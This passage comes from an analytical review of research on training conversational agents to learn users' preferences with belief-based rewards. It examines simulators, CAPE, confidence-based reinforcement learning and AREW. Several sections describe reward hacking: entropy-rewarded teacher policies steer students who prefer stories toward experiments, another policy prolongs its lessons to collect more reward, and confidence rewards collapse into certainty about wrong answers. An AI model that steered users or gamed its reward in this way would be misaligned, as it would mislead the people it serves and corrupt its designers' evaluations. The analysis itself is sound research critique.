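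These margins treat the policies' results as independent. If every policy advised the same 200 clients, comparing results client by client could be more sensitive. DiffAcc advised 11 more clients correctly than Ent, which would be a statistically clear lead if the two policies' results differed for no more than about 30 clients, but the success rates alone don't show how many differed. The margins also exclude random variation between training runs.

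The gap between DiffAcc and DiffEnt may also have been small because both were close to the highest success rate the test allowed. In the first version of their paper, Wan and colleagues report that a scripted adviser, which used a decision tree to pick the best action at each step, succeeded with 88% of clients. If the task did not change between versions, DiffAcc came within half a percentage point of this adviser and DiffEnt within four points.

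### New clients and familiar ones

Wan and colleagues report that the baseline generalised poorly from its training clients to new ones. They suggest that it memorised links between superficial details and strategies. If several training clients who mentioned gardening happened to need the same strategy, a policy could learn to recommend that strategy to any gardener without asking anything else.

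An intrinsic reward weakens the incentive to take this shortcut. A policy earns this reward as soon as an answer about injuries or temperament changes the belief, but earns none of it for questions it skips when it recommends a strategy because of the gardening. Useful questions also stay the same from one client to the next. This would explain why even the entropy rewards helped so much. The success rates don't test this explanation, which would require comparing how many of the five relevant attributes each policy asked about, with both familiar and new clients.

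Wan and colleagues may also have used the 200 test clients to choose which of the checkpoints saved during training to report, since they name only two groups of clients and no third group for that choice. If they picked the checkpoints that did best with the test clients, every trained policy's score would be somewhat too high. Picking the best of five equally good checkpoints with independent results would add about three points to a success rate of 85%. The real effect would be smaller, because results from the same clients tend to rise and fall together. It would also raise the baseline's score, and it couldn't account for a lead of 13 or 19 points.

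### What a task reward that depends on the client changes

An entropy reward would be the same if the adviser made the user model certain of the wrong strategy instead of the right one. Two features of the exercise task discourage that.

The first is the extrinsic reward. Suppose the eight strategies are equally common, so the belief starts with 3 bits of entropy. One adviser convinces the user model of a single strategy in its first turn, which earns 3 bits, and recommends that strategy in its second turn. It does the same with everyone, so it is right for one client in eight. Another adviser asks four honest questions, each of which removes 0.75 bits, and then makes the right recommendation. With a discount factor of 0.95, these are their expected rewards:

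| | Steers every client | Asks four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted fall in entropy (bits) | 3.00 | 2.78 |
| Discounted reward for a correct recommendation | 0.12 | 0.81 |

Honest questions reduce the adviser's entropy reward by 0.22 bits because the information arrives later, but they increase the task reward by 0.70. Steering therefore earns more total reward only if one bit of entropy has more than about 3.2 times the weight of a correct recommendation. Wan and colleagues gave the intrinsic reward a weight of 9 in the teaching task. At that weight, steering would earn more in this example too, so a task reward that depends on the user doesn't always prevent steering.

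Second, the clients are hard to steer because their backstories contain facts. A client with a bad knee will probably still have one after the agent praises running. A student's learning style is easier to influence, because a student who prefers stories can agree to an experiment without contradicting their instructions.

The teaching task lacks both protections. If the reward model gives a well-taught experiment and a well-taught story the same score, honest questions earn no extra task reward. Steering then earns more total reward at any weight on the information-gain reward, as long as it reduces the user model's uncertainty sooner.

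Wan and colleagues conclude that when the extrinsic reward does not depend on the user, the intrinsic reward has to be "grounded", meaning based on the true user type. Their two experiments are consistent with this, but the tasks also differ in the number of user types, whether those types rest on facts or preferences, and how the researchers measured success. A more direct test would keep the teaching task the same but give the reward model the student's preference. If the entropy policies then stopped failing students who prefer stories, the extrinsic reward would be the reason.

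### Students who like stories and students who like experiments

In the teaching task, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared pairs of lessons from two policies. It picked the lesson that better suited the student's true preference and, in a separate comparison, the better conversation. The results are win rates, so 50% means neither policy had an advantage.

Wan and colleagues published the results in April 2025 and revised them in July. In the April version, all three accuracy-based rewards beat the baseline on personalisation, though only one also beat it on quality:

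| April version, share of wins against the baseline | Personalisation | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAcc | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| DiffLogAcc | 74% | 57.5% |
| Acc | 63% | 40.5% |

The percentages are all multiples of 0.25, which is consistent with 400 comparisons per pair of policies. If so, the margin of sampling error is at most 4.9 points, well below the leads on personalisation.

Their training record shows that the improvement came from learning to ask about the student's preference. They stopped lessons after the first, second or third turn and checked how much probability the user model gave to the student's true style. By 10,000 training steps, the DiffAcc policy had learned to ask in its opening turn. The baseline never learned to ask, and its user-model accuracy was above chance mainly because some students volunteered their preference.

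Wan and colleagues hoped the chatbot would start with an open question. In their illustration of the method, a standard chatbot introduces the respiratory system and goes straight to hands-on activities, while a personalised one first asks how the student usually likes to learn. The student there who doesn't want activities objects to them, so even the standard chatbot's proposal would reveal something about the student. The simulated students in the published example dialogues are less forthcoming and tend to go along with what the teacher suggests.

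The first-turn measurement uses the same user model that supplied the reward, so a policy could score well just by learning to produce transcripts that this model classifies correctly. Gemini's evaluation of the lessons is a separate check, and it also favoured DiffAcc.

With the entropy rewards, the results depended completely on the student. These are the figures from the July version, which fit 158 comparisons for each type of student:

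| July version, personalisation wins against the baseline | Story lovers | Hands-on students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ent | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| DiffEnt | 0% | 96% | 48% |

On average, the entropy policies looked about as good as the baseline. The separate figures that Wan and colleagues published show that the policies served one group much better than the baseline did and the other much worse. Chance can't explain this difference, because a policy that truly won even 2% of its comparisons with story lovers would win none of 158 only about 4% of the time.

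The table lists Ent as winning 100% of the time against the baseline with hands-on students, and the baseline as winning 11% in the same match-up, so one of the figures must be wrong. If the 11% is correct, Ent won at most 89%. The contrast between the two groups is very large either way.

### The teacher who insists on experiments

In one dialogue that Wan and colleagues chose as an example, the student says they like to learn through stories, but the teacher, a policy trained with an entropy reward, insists on hands-on work. The lesson would be good for a hands-on student, and this kind of mismatch is what the win rates would lead us to expect.

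According to Wan and colleagues, the policy learns this controlling behaviour because it makes the user model more confident that the student belongs to one particular type. For example, a lesson full of experiments makes the student look like someone who enjoys them.

The example casts doubt on an assumption in the April version, where Wan and colleagues describe the user model as an "oracle" that makes the best possible use of everything in the transcript. Such a model would take into account the student's request for stories and treat the teacher's insistence as information about the teacher. If the policy did lead the user model to predict that this student preferred hands-on work, the user model was not making the best possible use of the transcript.

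The win rates don't show whether the policy shifted the user model's belief towards hands-on work. They come from Gemini's judgments of how well the lessons suited the students, so they establish only that the entropy policies taught hands-on lessons to everyone. The most direct evidence would be the user model's belief at each turn of a lesson with a story lover. If Wan and colleagues are right, the probability it assigns to hands-on work should be high at the end of those lessons, and much of the rise should come when the teacher speaks rather than when the student replies.

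The extrinsic reward may instead have caused the behaviour. The reward model does not account for the student's preference, so if it happened to score experiments highly, any policy might learn to teach that way. Wan and colleagues blame the extrinsic reward for much of the problem. But the baseline, which trained on that reward alone, instead taught through what it called a "role-playing video", a blend of styles that matched neither of the two true preferences but received a spuriously high score.

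However, the baseline had the same reward model as the entropy policies and didn't end up teaching every student through experiments, so the entropy reward must have changed what the policy learned. Plausibly, a blend of styles gives the user model mixed evidence and leaves it more uncertain than a purely hands-on lesson would. The extrinsic reward would then have allowed a policy that ignored the student, and the entropy reward would have pushed the policy towards whichever style was easiest to recognise.

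The baseline's role-playing may also help explain why the win rates were so extreme. Role-play is closer to a story than an experiment is, so when Gemini compared the two lessons, the baseline's would usually suit a story lover better, and the entropy policy's would usually suit a hands-on student better. If the baseline had given stories to a random half of its students, the win rates would probably have been less extreme, even if the entropy policies had behaved the same way.

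Wan and colleagues favoured checkpoints with a high intrinsic reward, which could also have sharpened the contrast. With an accuracy-based reward, this favours teachers that find out the student's true preference, but with an entropy reward it favours teachers that leave the user model most certain, which may be those that steer students the most. Checkpoints with lower intrinsic reward might have treated story lovers better. Still, a designer who trusted the entropy reward would have chosen the same way and ended up with the same teacher.

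### Longer lessons and worse conversations

Better personalisation sometimes came with lower quality. In the July version, lessons from the Acc policy won only 12.66% of quality comparisons with the baseline, while lessons from the DiffLogAcc policy won 54.43%.

Lesson length explains part of the difference, because Acc rewards every turn in which the belief is right. Wan and colleagues tracked the number of turns during training and the share of lessons that finished within the ten-turn limit, and found that the Acc policy learned to prolong its lessons while the DiffLogAcc policy did not. When Gemini compared lessons from the two policies directly in the April version, it chose the DiffLogAcc lesson in 81.25% of cases.

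In the exercise task, by contrast, Acc succeeded with 84% of clients. The success rate depends only on the final recommendation. A user might mind an adviser that took longer than necessary, but neither the success rate nor the extrinsic reward would penalize the delay.

The quality comparison gives the baseline an advantage. The baseline's reward model learned from pairs of lessons labelled with the same prompt that Gemini later used to judge quality, so the baseline was in effect trained only for this test, while the other policies also had to pursue a second aim. The quality judgement also ignores the student's preference, so a well-taught lesson could win even if it was taught in a way the student didn't prefer.

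DiffLogAcc may have only drawn with the baseline, though that would still be a good result against such an opponent. On their project page, Wan and colleagues describe its conversations as "significantly higher quality" than the baseline's. But the July percentages fit 316 comparisons, which puts the 95% range for its win rate at 48.9% to 59.9%, and that range includes 50%. The April figure of 57.5% does support the claim, because its range of 52.7% to 62.3% is entirely above 50%.

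It is harder to explain why DiffLogAcc did better than DiffAcc on quality, winning 63.75% of their direct comparisons in April. Both are differential rewards, so length shouldn't explain the difference, and they did about equally well on personalisation. The logarithm penalises a confident mistake much more heavily than the plain probability does, so a policy trained on it might be more careful about what it implies about the student. The difference might also be due to chance in training. One policy for each reward isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

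### One reward, two opposite results

In the April version of the paper, the policy trained with the information-gain reward beat the baseline on personalisation in 74% of comparisons, about as often as DiffLogAcc. In the July version, the information-gain policy won only 6.96% of comparisons.

| Share of wins against the baseline | April 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGain, personalisation | 74% | 6.96% |
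| Acc, quality | 40.5% | 12.66% |
| DiffLogAcc, quality | 57.5% | 54.43% |

With 400 comparisons in April and 316 in July, sampling error would explain only about five points of the 67-point fall. The two InfoGain policies must have taught very differently, perhaps because they came from separate training runs or different stages of training.

The reward itself makes such a reversal possible. A policy can earn it as intended, by asking an open question whose answer changes the user model's belief. It can also move the belief back and forth, which earns far more reward over ten turns but takes longer to learn. A checkpoint saved before the policy learns this could personalise well, while a later one could be useless. This is only a conjecture. The two percentages don't confirm that the July policy had learned to flip the user model's belief, and it may instead have pushed steadily towards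 one style.

Whatever the cause, neither figure is a reliable measure of how well InfoGain works. The result for Acc on quality also changed a lot, which suggests that some other win rates might shift by tens of points if someone repeated the training. The finding that entropy policies favour hands-on students is more reliable because it appears in both versions. In April, too, the Ent policy did best with hands-on students and worst with story lovers.

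The April version reports the scripted adviser's success rate on the exercise task and gives examples of the user model's beliefs, but only the revision compares trained policies on that task. The April version also describes the two styles in the teaching data as lectures and hands-on activities, although the results refer to storytelling.

The April version also gets the sign of DiffEnt wrong. It prints the reward as the entropy after the turn minus the entropy before it, which would reward the policy for making the user model less certain. The potential it gives for the same reward has the opposite sign, so this is probably a printing error. If the training code had contained the same error, the DiffEnt policy would have learned to hide the student's preference.

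The version dated 7 July 2025 is the one to rely on where the two disagree. Wan and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, where the abstract follows the July text almost word for word, including the claim about better generalisation.

### Two styles, one family of judges

Steering earns unusually high rewards when there are only two learning styles. A teacher that gives everyone the same lesson is right for half of its students, and a single well-chosen proposal can bring the user model's probability for one style close to 1. With twenty equally common styles, always teaching the same one would suit only 5% of students. The accuracy-based rewards would then penalise steering much more often, but the entropy rewards would treat it the same as with two styles.

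The small number of user types also helps the honest policies, because one open question is usually enough when the only possible answers are stories and experiments. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their user types are simple and that the method may help less when users can't easily put their preferences into words. The exercise task is closer to that situation, because clients couldn't name the right strategy and the adviser had to infer it from several answers. DiffAcc's 19-point lead on that task is therefore better evidence that the method can teach an agent to do more than ask one question.

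The simulated students, the reward model and the user model are all Gemma models, and Gemini made the final comparisons. Google developed both families, so they may have similar biases in how they classify a lesson as hands-on or portray a satisfied student. Any error they share would affect both the training and the evaluation. A panel of teachers could check for this by reading the same pairs of lessons. They could also check whether the students learned more about the subject when the lesson matched their preferred style, which the win rates don't measure.

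The win rates are also inconsistent with one another. In April, DiffAcc beat the baseline in 75.25% of personalisation comparisons and Acc did so in 63%. If a single number could describe how well each policy personalises, DiffAcc should have beaten Acc in about 64% of their direct comparisons, but it won 50.25%. Gemini apparently applied different criteria depending on which two lessons it was comparing, so a policy's win rate against the baseline partly reflects the baseline's peculiarities, such as its tendency toward role-playing videos.

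All the policies were also small compared with language models in public use. A larger policy could be better at drawing out what a student wants, but it could just as easily be better at persuading a user model. A larger user model would presumably be harder to persuade. However, the user model in these experiments had over three times as many parameters as the policy, and if Wan and colleagues are right about the controlling behaviour, the policy still learned to mislead it.

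## When nobody can say what the user's true type is

Wan and colleagues could reward accuracy because they knew every simulated student's preference in advance. A designer who trains an agent on real students has to get that information some other way, or reward certainty and hope that the agent is right when it is certain. The designer needs preference labels only for training, so they could collect them from a few thousand people and then give the finished agent to everyone else. Even expensive labels may be worth collecting if they are usually right and the agent can't influence them.

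### Simulated users and real ones

The simulator's script is the easiest label to get for a user's type. Every simulated conversation comes with one, and the agent can't change it because it exists before the conversation starts. But the script only records which preference the simulator was instructed to act out. If the language model that plays the student doesn't act as people with that preference do, the agent learns how the simulator shows the preference rather than how people do.

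Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much this matters. They trained several copies of a small, 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator each copy practised on. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two judge models scored each finished conversation. Unlike the assistant, the judges had access to the simulated user's goal, so this reward also relied on a script.

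Then 283 people talked to the assistants and chose between them. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points). This assistant earned more reward from its simulator after training, but people showed no clear preference for it. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the role-play version 57.3% of the time (both ±3.8 points).

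Role-play did better on WildBench, an automatic benchmark that uses tasks from real conversations. There, the role-play assistant beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons. Giving the role-playing model a range of personalities raised this to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the fine-tuned simulator. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters raised its figure to 75.0%, while enlarging the role-playing one helped little or not at all. The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and editing, and made no clear difference for mathematics and coding. Teaching someone in the way they like to learn is presumably closer to creative writing, where there's no single right answer and the user's taste matters.

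Suh and colleagues' trial shows that a gain measured against a role-playing simulator can vanish completely with people. But they rewarded general helpfulness rather than learning about the user, so the trial doesn't show how a policy trained with one of Wan and colleagues' rewards would do with people.

Using a stronger model doesn't seem to make the simulated user much more convincing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, found that GPT-5 sounded little more like real users than a model with 8 billion parameters, because its replies were wordy and hedged, like an assistant's. They trained the smaller model with a reward that is high when a judge can't tell its reply from the real user's. People shown both replies then mistook the simulated one for the real user's 57% of the time in chat conversations and 50% of the time on Reddit threads.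 These scores measure how human each reply sounds. A simulated story lover who agrees too readily to an experiment might still pass, since real people sometimes agree too.

A cooperative simulator can also hide a fault in the agent it trains. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to ask about users' preferences in ordinary language. In a published example, the agent began every question with a version of "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never mentioned, such as a liking for "auditory repetition". The simulated user never objected, though a real person would probably have asked what the agent was talking about. Four of the simulated user's five answers were uninformative, such as "I'm not sure, whatever you think is best", and the agent never discovered either of the two things this user cared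 about.

### Profiles collected before the conversation

The main experiments of Bose and colleagues use a richer kind of label, a complete preference profile. It records which features of an explanation a user cares about, such as humour or formal definitions, and how strongly. They have profiles for 50 simulated users on each of 100 problems in four subjects. The agent can ask about 15 features but has only five questions. A typical user cares about two to four features, so five questions chosen at random would find about one of them.

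CAPE gets around this by learning which preferences go together. It fits a small model to the complete profiles, with one Bayesian linear regression per feature and about 12,000 parameters in all. When a new user rejects a conversational tone, the model raises the estimated probability that they want formal definitions, and the next question is about those. After five answers, CAPE predicts the whole profile, including features it never asked about, and a separate language model writes the explanation.

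For comparison, Bose and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, with a reward at the end based on how well the explanation suited the user. In the table, an explanation written without any knowledge of the user scores 0, and one written with the user's full profile scores 100.

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
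| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

CAPE averages 80.8 and reinforcement learning 68.5. Both methods used the same profiles, but the language model trained with reinforcement learning learned from them only through a single score at the end of each conversation. It settled on a fixed list of questions, and in mathematics it asked every user the same ones regardless of their answers. In three of the four subjects, it did worse than asking nothing and assuming that the user was average. CAPE beats that assumption by about five points, which is a fairer measure of the value of its questions than its lead over reinforcement learning.

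CAPE's belief is trustworthy for reasons that don't hold for most dialogue agents. Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and the questions come from a fixed list, so the agent can't phrase one suggestively. Some versions of CAPE choose the question with the highest expected information gain, but no policy trains on it, so none can learn to exploit it. The best method of choosing questions also beat random choice by only about 0.01 on the judge's five-point scale.

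Bose and colleagues suggest, as a next step, keeping the belief model frozen and training a policy with a reward at each turn, such as information gain. Wan and colleagues use a similar design, but with a prompted language model instead of a belief model fitted to complete profiles. The proposed experiment would help separate faults in the reward from faults in the user model.

The agent can't influence a profile taken beforehand, but the profile can be out of date, and it covers only the listed features. Applying correlations from a population to a particular user can also stereotype them. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users are more consistent than people, and that their work doesn't address preferences people haven't formed yet.

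### Asking people, or watching what they choose

With real users, the simplest label is what they say about themselves in a questionnaire. People may not know how they learn best, and they may give the answer they think sounds good. Some of these errors do little harm. Suppose 10% of students tick the wrong box at random, and the reward is the change in the probability of the ticked type. With two types, a rise of $x$ in the probability of the true type then earns

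$$0.9x - 0.1x = 0.8x$$

on average. Every reward shrinks by a fifth, and the ranking of questions stays the same.

Labelling errors are worse when they all go in one direction. If 20% of story lovers say they prefer experiments and no hands-on student makes the opposite mistake, 60% of students are labelled "hands-on" although only half of them are. A teacher that pushes every belief from 50/50 to 90/10 in favour of hands-on work then gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, compared with zero if the labels were accurate. The open question in the earlier example still earns more, at 0.16, but the teacher would be learning the questionnaire's bias along with the students' tastes.

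The timing of the questionnaire matters more than its accuracy. If students fill it in after the lesson, the teacher has had ten turns to influence their answers. The teacher has had the same chance to influence a label taken from later behaviour, such as which lesson a student opens the following week. Clicks are plentiful, take no extra effort from the user, and reflect what people do instead of what they say about themselves. But students can click only on what they see, and what they have just been doing may shape what they want next.

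Suppose the teacher steers every student towards experiments, and a share $c$ of the story lovers then open an experiment the following week. It makes no difference to the reward whether their taste has changed or whether the experiment was simply at the top of the page. The label says "hands-on" for all the hands-on students and for those story lovers, so the average change in the probability of the labelled type is

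$$0.4\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{c}{2}\right) - 0.4\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{c}{2}\right) = 0.4c.$$

Steering earns more than the open question when $c$ is above 40%. With the logarithmic reward, steering earns an average of $-0.737 + 1.585c$ bits and still wins when $c$ is above about 63%. A proper scoring rule makes honest prediction of the label the best strategy, but an agent that produces the label it predicted has also predicted honestly. Without the logarithm, if $c$ reached 100%, steering would earn 0.4 from every student, as much as a teacher that had found out each student's true preference and reached a 90/10 belief in it.

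The safest remedy is to record the label before the agent speaks. If that is impossible, a designer could randomly assign some students to a teacher that doesn't steer and compare their labels with those of the agent's students. If half of the teacher's students open an experiment the following week and three-quarters of the agent's students do, the agent is affecting the label, even if nobody can say which students it has affected.

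Neither remedy distinguishes a manipulated taste from an acquired one. A pupil who had never done an experiment might discover during the lesson that experiments are wonderful. If the pupil's type had been labelled before the lesson, a good teacher would lose reward for believing the pupil.

### Reasoning models trained on their own confidence

All these labels take effort to collect, which is one reason to return to rewarding certainty. The earlier proof allows this if the beliefs stay calibrated whatever the policy does. Experiments on mathematics problems show how far confidence can replace labels in practice, because researchers can withhold the correct answers from training and use them afterwards to check the results.

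Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded language models for low entropy and nothing else. Whenever a model writes a token, it has a probability for every token it might have written. The reward is the negative entropy of those probabilities, averaged over the whole response. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, as percentages of correct answers:

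| | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | AMC | AIME | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Random rewards | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 |
| Reward for the answer's format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Reward for confidence | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

Rewarding confidence raised the average by 7.5 points. Random rewards also raised it by about 2.6 points, so only roughly five points of the gain can be attributed to confidence itself. The AIME figures cover just 30 problems.

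In four of the five columns, the models trained on the same problems they were later tested on, though without the answers. Only GSM8K has a separate test set, and there five of the six models gained 1.1 points or less. The sixth, Mistral 7B, went from 38.1% to 49.2%. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that a model can be confidently wrong and that such errors could make their method "fail catastrophically".

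He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested for that failure and found it with every confidence reward they tried. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. For one of the rewards, the model answers each problem several times, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward of 1. At first this worked as well as training on the correct answers, but later accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they could find, this collapse happened after about 1,000 steps.

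The mathematics of the vote explains both phases. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. An update carried through to its optimum changes the odds to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. Suppose each update doubles the odds. A model that gives one answer 60% of the time has odds of 1.5, and after five updates the odds are 48, or 98%. If the majority answer is right, a model that used to be right on 60% of its attempts is now right on 98% of them. If it is wrong, the model is now wrong almost every time. He and colleagues prove that the process ends in complete certainty about whatever answer led at the start, as long as the lead never changes hands and every update increases it.

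They call this sharpening, and they saw it when they trained a model on one problem at a time with an entropy reward. On 22 of 25 problems, the model's answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence rose. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

The rewards also failed in different ways. A reward for the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average entropy produced repetition, since a phrase is easy to predict once the model has written it a few times. Voting decayed more slowly than these rewards.

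The time to collapse depended mostly on the model. For one version of a small Qwen model, already trained on worked solutions, the reward agreed with the correct answers more than 80% of the time throughout training. For a base version, agreement had fallen to nearly zero by step 200. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to test which models are worth training further, since the test takes little compute. They describe it as needing no correct answers, but they define collapse by comparing the reward with the correct answers. A designer who has only the confidence reward would just see it keep rising.

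Performance held steady for 600 steps when the model trained on 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more. In one test, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems where its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32 and the model's answers were becoming unanimous, yet its scores on two other sets of problems went up.

### What carries over to beliefs about users

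With users too, a confidence reward should help when the model's leading hypothesis is usually right before training begins, and magnify the error when it isn't. But there is less reason to expect the model to start out right about a user than about a mathematics problem. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, and the model's confidence partly reflects whether it has found the solution. A request to explain photosynthesis gives almost no evidence of whether the student likes stories, so before its first question the model has only its idea of what students generally like.

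Sharpening that idea can even look like progress. Suppose 60% of students prefer hands-on work, and an agent that asks nothing guesses "hands-on" for a random 60% of students. It is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. After the five doublings above, it guesses "hands-on" nearly every time and is right in almost 60%. Its accuracy has risen by nearly eight points, though it has learned nothing about any student. The logarithmic score does show the problem, falling from −0.97 bits for the calibrated 60/40 belief to −2.26.

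The result about small training sets is less reassuring than it seems, because training on 32 problems with wrong majority answers improved results on other problems but left the answers to those 32 wrong. In a conversation, the agent is supposed to find out about the student it is teaching, and that same student would get the wrong lesson. An assistant in wide use would also train on far more than 128 people.

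The theorem by He and colleagues is about a model whose own answers supply the confidence. It doesn't apply directly to a frozen user model, because that model's weights can't sharpen. But what the policy says can still make the user model more certain, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on how sure the solver sounds.

He and colleagues expect more from checks outside the model, such as running a program or verifying a proof, because these don't weaken as the model improves. A preference can't be checked this way. The closest substitute is to give the student a short story and see what happens, but that again means taking the label from later behaviour, with the same problems as before.

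### A belief that concentrates on the wrong answer

An entropy reward can work in conversation, at least when the user's answers are facts. In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) built a system that questions a user and keeps an explicit belief, then trained a smaller model to imitate that system. In the medical test, the system is given a patient's complaint and a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis, and can ask a simulated patient up to 25 questions.

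In BALAR, a language model proposes the unknowns, such as what triggers a headache, and writes candidate questions. It also labels each possible answer "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely" for each value of each unknown. The program converts these labels to weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, updates the belief by Bayes' rule and picks the question expected to give the most information. If the remaining questions can't reduce the uncertainty enough, BALAR adds a new unknown.

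That last step partly solves the problem of a student who isn't on the list. Without it, accuracy in one comparison fell from 67.9% to 58.6%. But adding an unknown raises the entropy of the belief, so an agent rewarded for low entropy would lose reward for noticing that its list was too short. BALAR avoids this problem because it chooses its questions with a formula and receives no reward.

Echarghaoui and colleagues first trained the smaller model to copy BALAR's questions, then trained it with an entropy reward. A frozen 32-billion-parameter model estimated the probability of each diagnosis before and after the patient's reply, and the reward for the question was the drop in the entropy of those probabilities. Calculating the reward doesn't require the correct diagnosis. When the frozen model chose a diagnosis from the resulting conversation, it was right 67.5% of the time with questions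 from the untrained model, 72.9% after the copying stage and 75.6% after the entropy reward.

The reward itself therefore contributed 2.7 points, measured on 140 patients who appear in all 18 runs. The trained model still asked few distinct questions, typically about seven in 25 turns, up from two or three. It would have been difficult to steer the patient, who, like the exercise clients, answered from a file of facts, and each question was rewarded separately.

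Echarghaoui and colleagues also checked how BALAR's belief changed. Over 25 questions, the average entropy of the diagnosis fell from about 2.0 bits to 1.2, and the average probability of the leading diagnosis rose from 0.35 to 0.66. They point out that this shows concentration, "not necessarily" convergence to the correct answer. The leading diagnosis was right for 62.9% of patients. When the language model reread the conversation and gave its own answer, it was right for 73.6%, so the belief had lost some of the information in the conversation. In a set of detective cases, the belief was more accurate than the final answer, at 63.0% compared with 47.0%.

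For every model tested, the beliefs were overconfident on the medical cases and underconfident on the detective cases, so a correction fitted to one task would have worsened calibration on the other. Replacing the program's weights for the labels with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 made the system more certain at every step and cut its medical accuracy from 73.6% to 52.1%.

Asking the right questions didn't guarantee a correct belief either. For each patient, another language model listed the unknowns that mattered and their true values. In the 93 conversations that used all 25 questions, BALAR asked about 98% of those unknowns. But its values for 38% of them were missing or wrong, and it got every one right for only 28% of patients. The language model's reference values may contain errors, but the gap between what BALAR asked about and what it got right is very large.

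### When poor updating hides a good question

An agent that misreads the answers it receives gets little reward for asking good questions, as the earlier experiment with fixed questions showed. Poor questions, in turn, give the agent little practice at updating its belief. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* calls this trap information self-locking. Under the paper's bound, when the agent is weak at both questioning and updating, the improvement in its questioning from one training step is at most proportional to how well it already updates its belief.

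In a test on medical conversations, reinforcement learning made the agent better at the task but less dependent on what the patient said. Replacing everything the patient said with "Unknown" cut the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50 before training, but only from 61.00 to 55.50 afterwards. The trained agent also stuck to its initial judgement more often.

Their remedy, AREW, moves credit between the turns of a conversation without changing the final reward. It marks each question as good if the reply revealed something new and bad if it didn't. In a conversation with four good questions and two bad ones, each good question gains a quarter of a fixed amount of credit and each bad one loses half of it, so the total doesn't change. AREW can also mark the agent's updates as good or bad, depending on whether the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer went up or down.

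Marking the questions needs no label, while marking the updates does. The researchers compared the two on seven tasks with two models. Three of the results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Average score | Final reward only | Questions marked | Questions and updates marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a user's preferences | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Medical diagnosis | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Troubleshooting, hard version | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

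Marking the questions alone helped in all 14 combinations, with a median gain of about 12 points. Marking the updates as well improved on that in 11 of them. The preference task matters most here. In it, the agent has to work out how much a user cares about each of several attributes by asking the user to choose between two items. For Qwen, the label made the largest difference on this task.

Part of the benefit may not depend on the marks being right. In the preference task, the researchers reversed each mark at random with a given probability. The score dropped from 80.3 to 40.0 when they reversed 10% of the marks, rose to 65.0 at 20% and fell to 22.3 at 40%. At 50% the marks carry no information, yet the agent scored 30.3, compared with 18.3 without any marks. These uneven results suggest that scores vary a lot between single training runs.

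AREW uses the correct answer in its final reward, even when only its label-free half is applied. It also doesn't guard against leading questions. In the preference task, a fixed rule computes the user's choices from the hidden preferences, so the user can't agree out of politeness. But when a teacher proposes an experiment, a student might say "yes, I'd love that" just to be polite. The teacher would seem to have learned something new about the student, and AREW would mark the question as good. If the student actually prefers stories, marking the teacher's update would correct this, but only if someone had recorded that preference.
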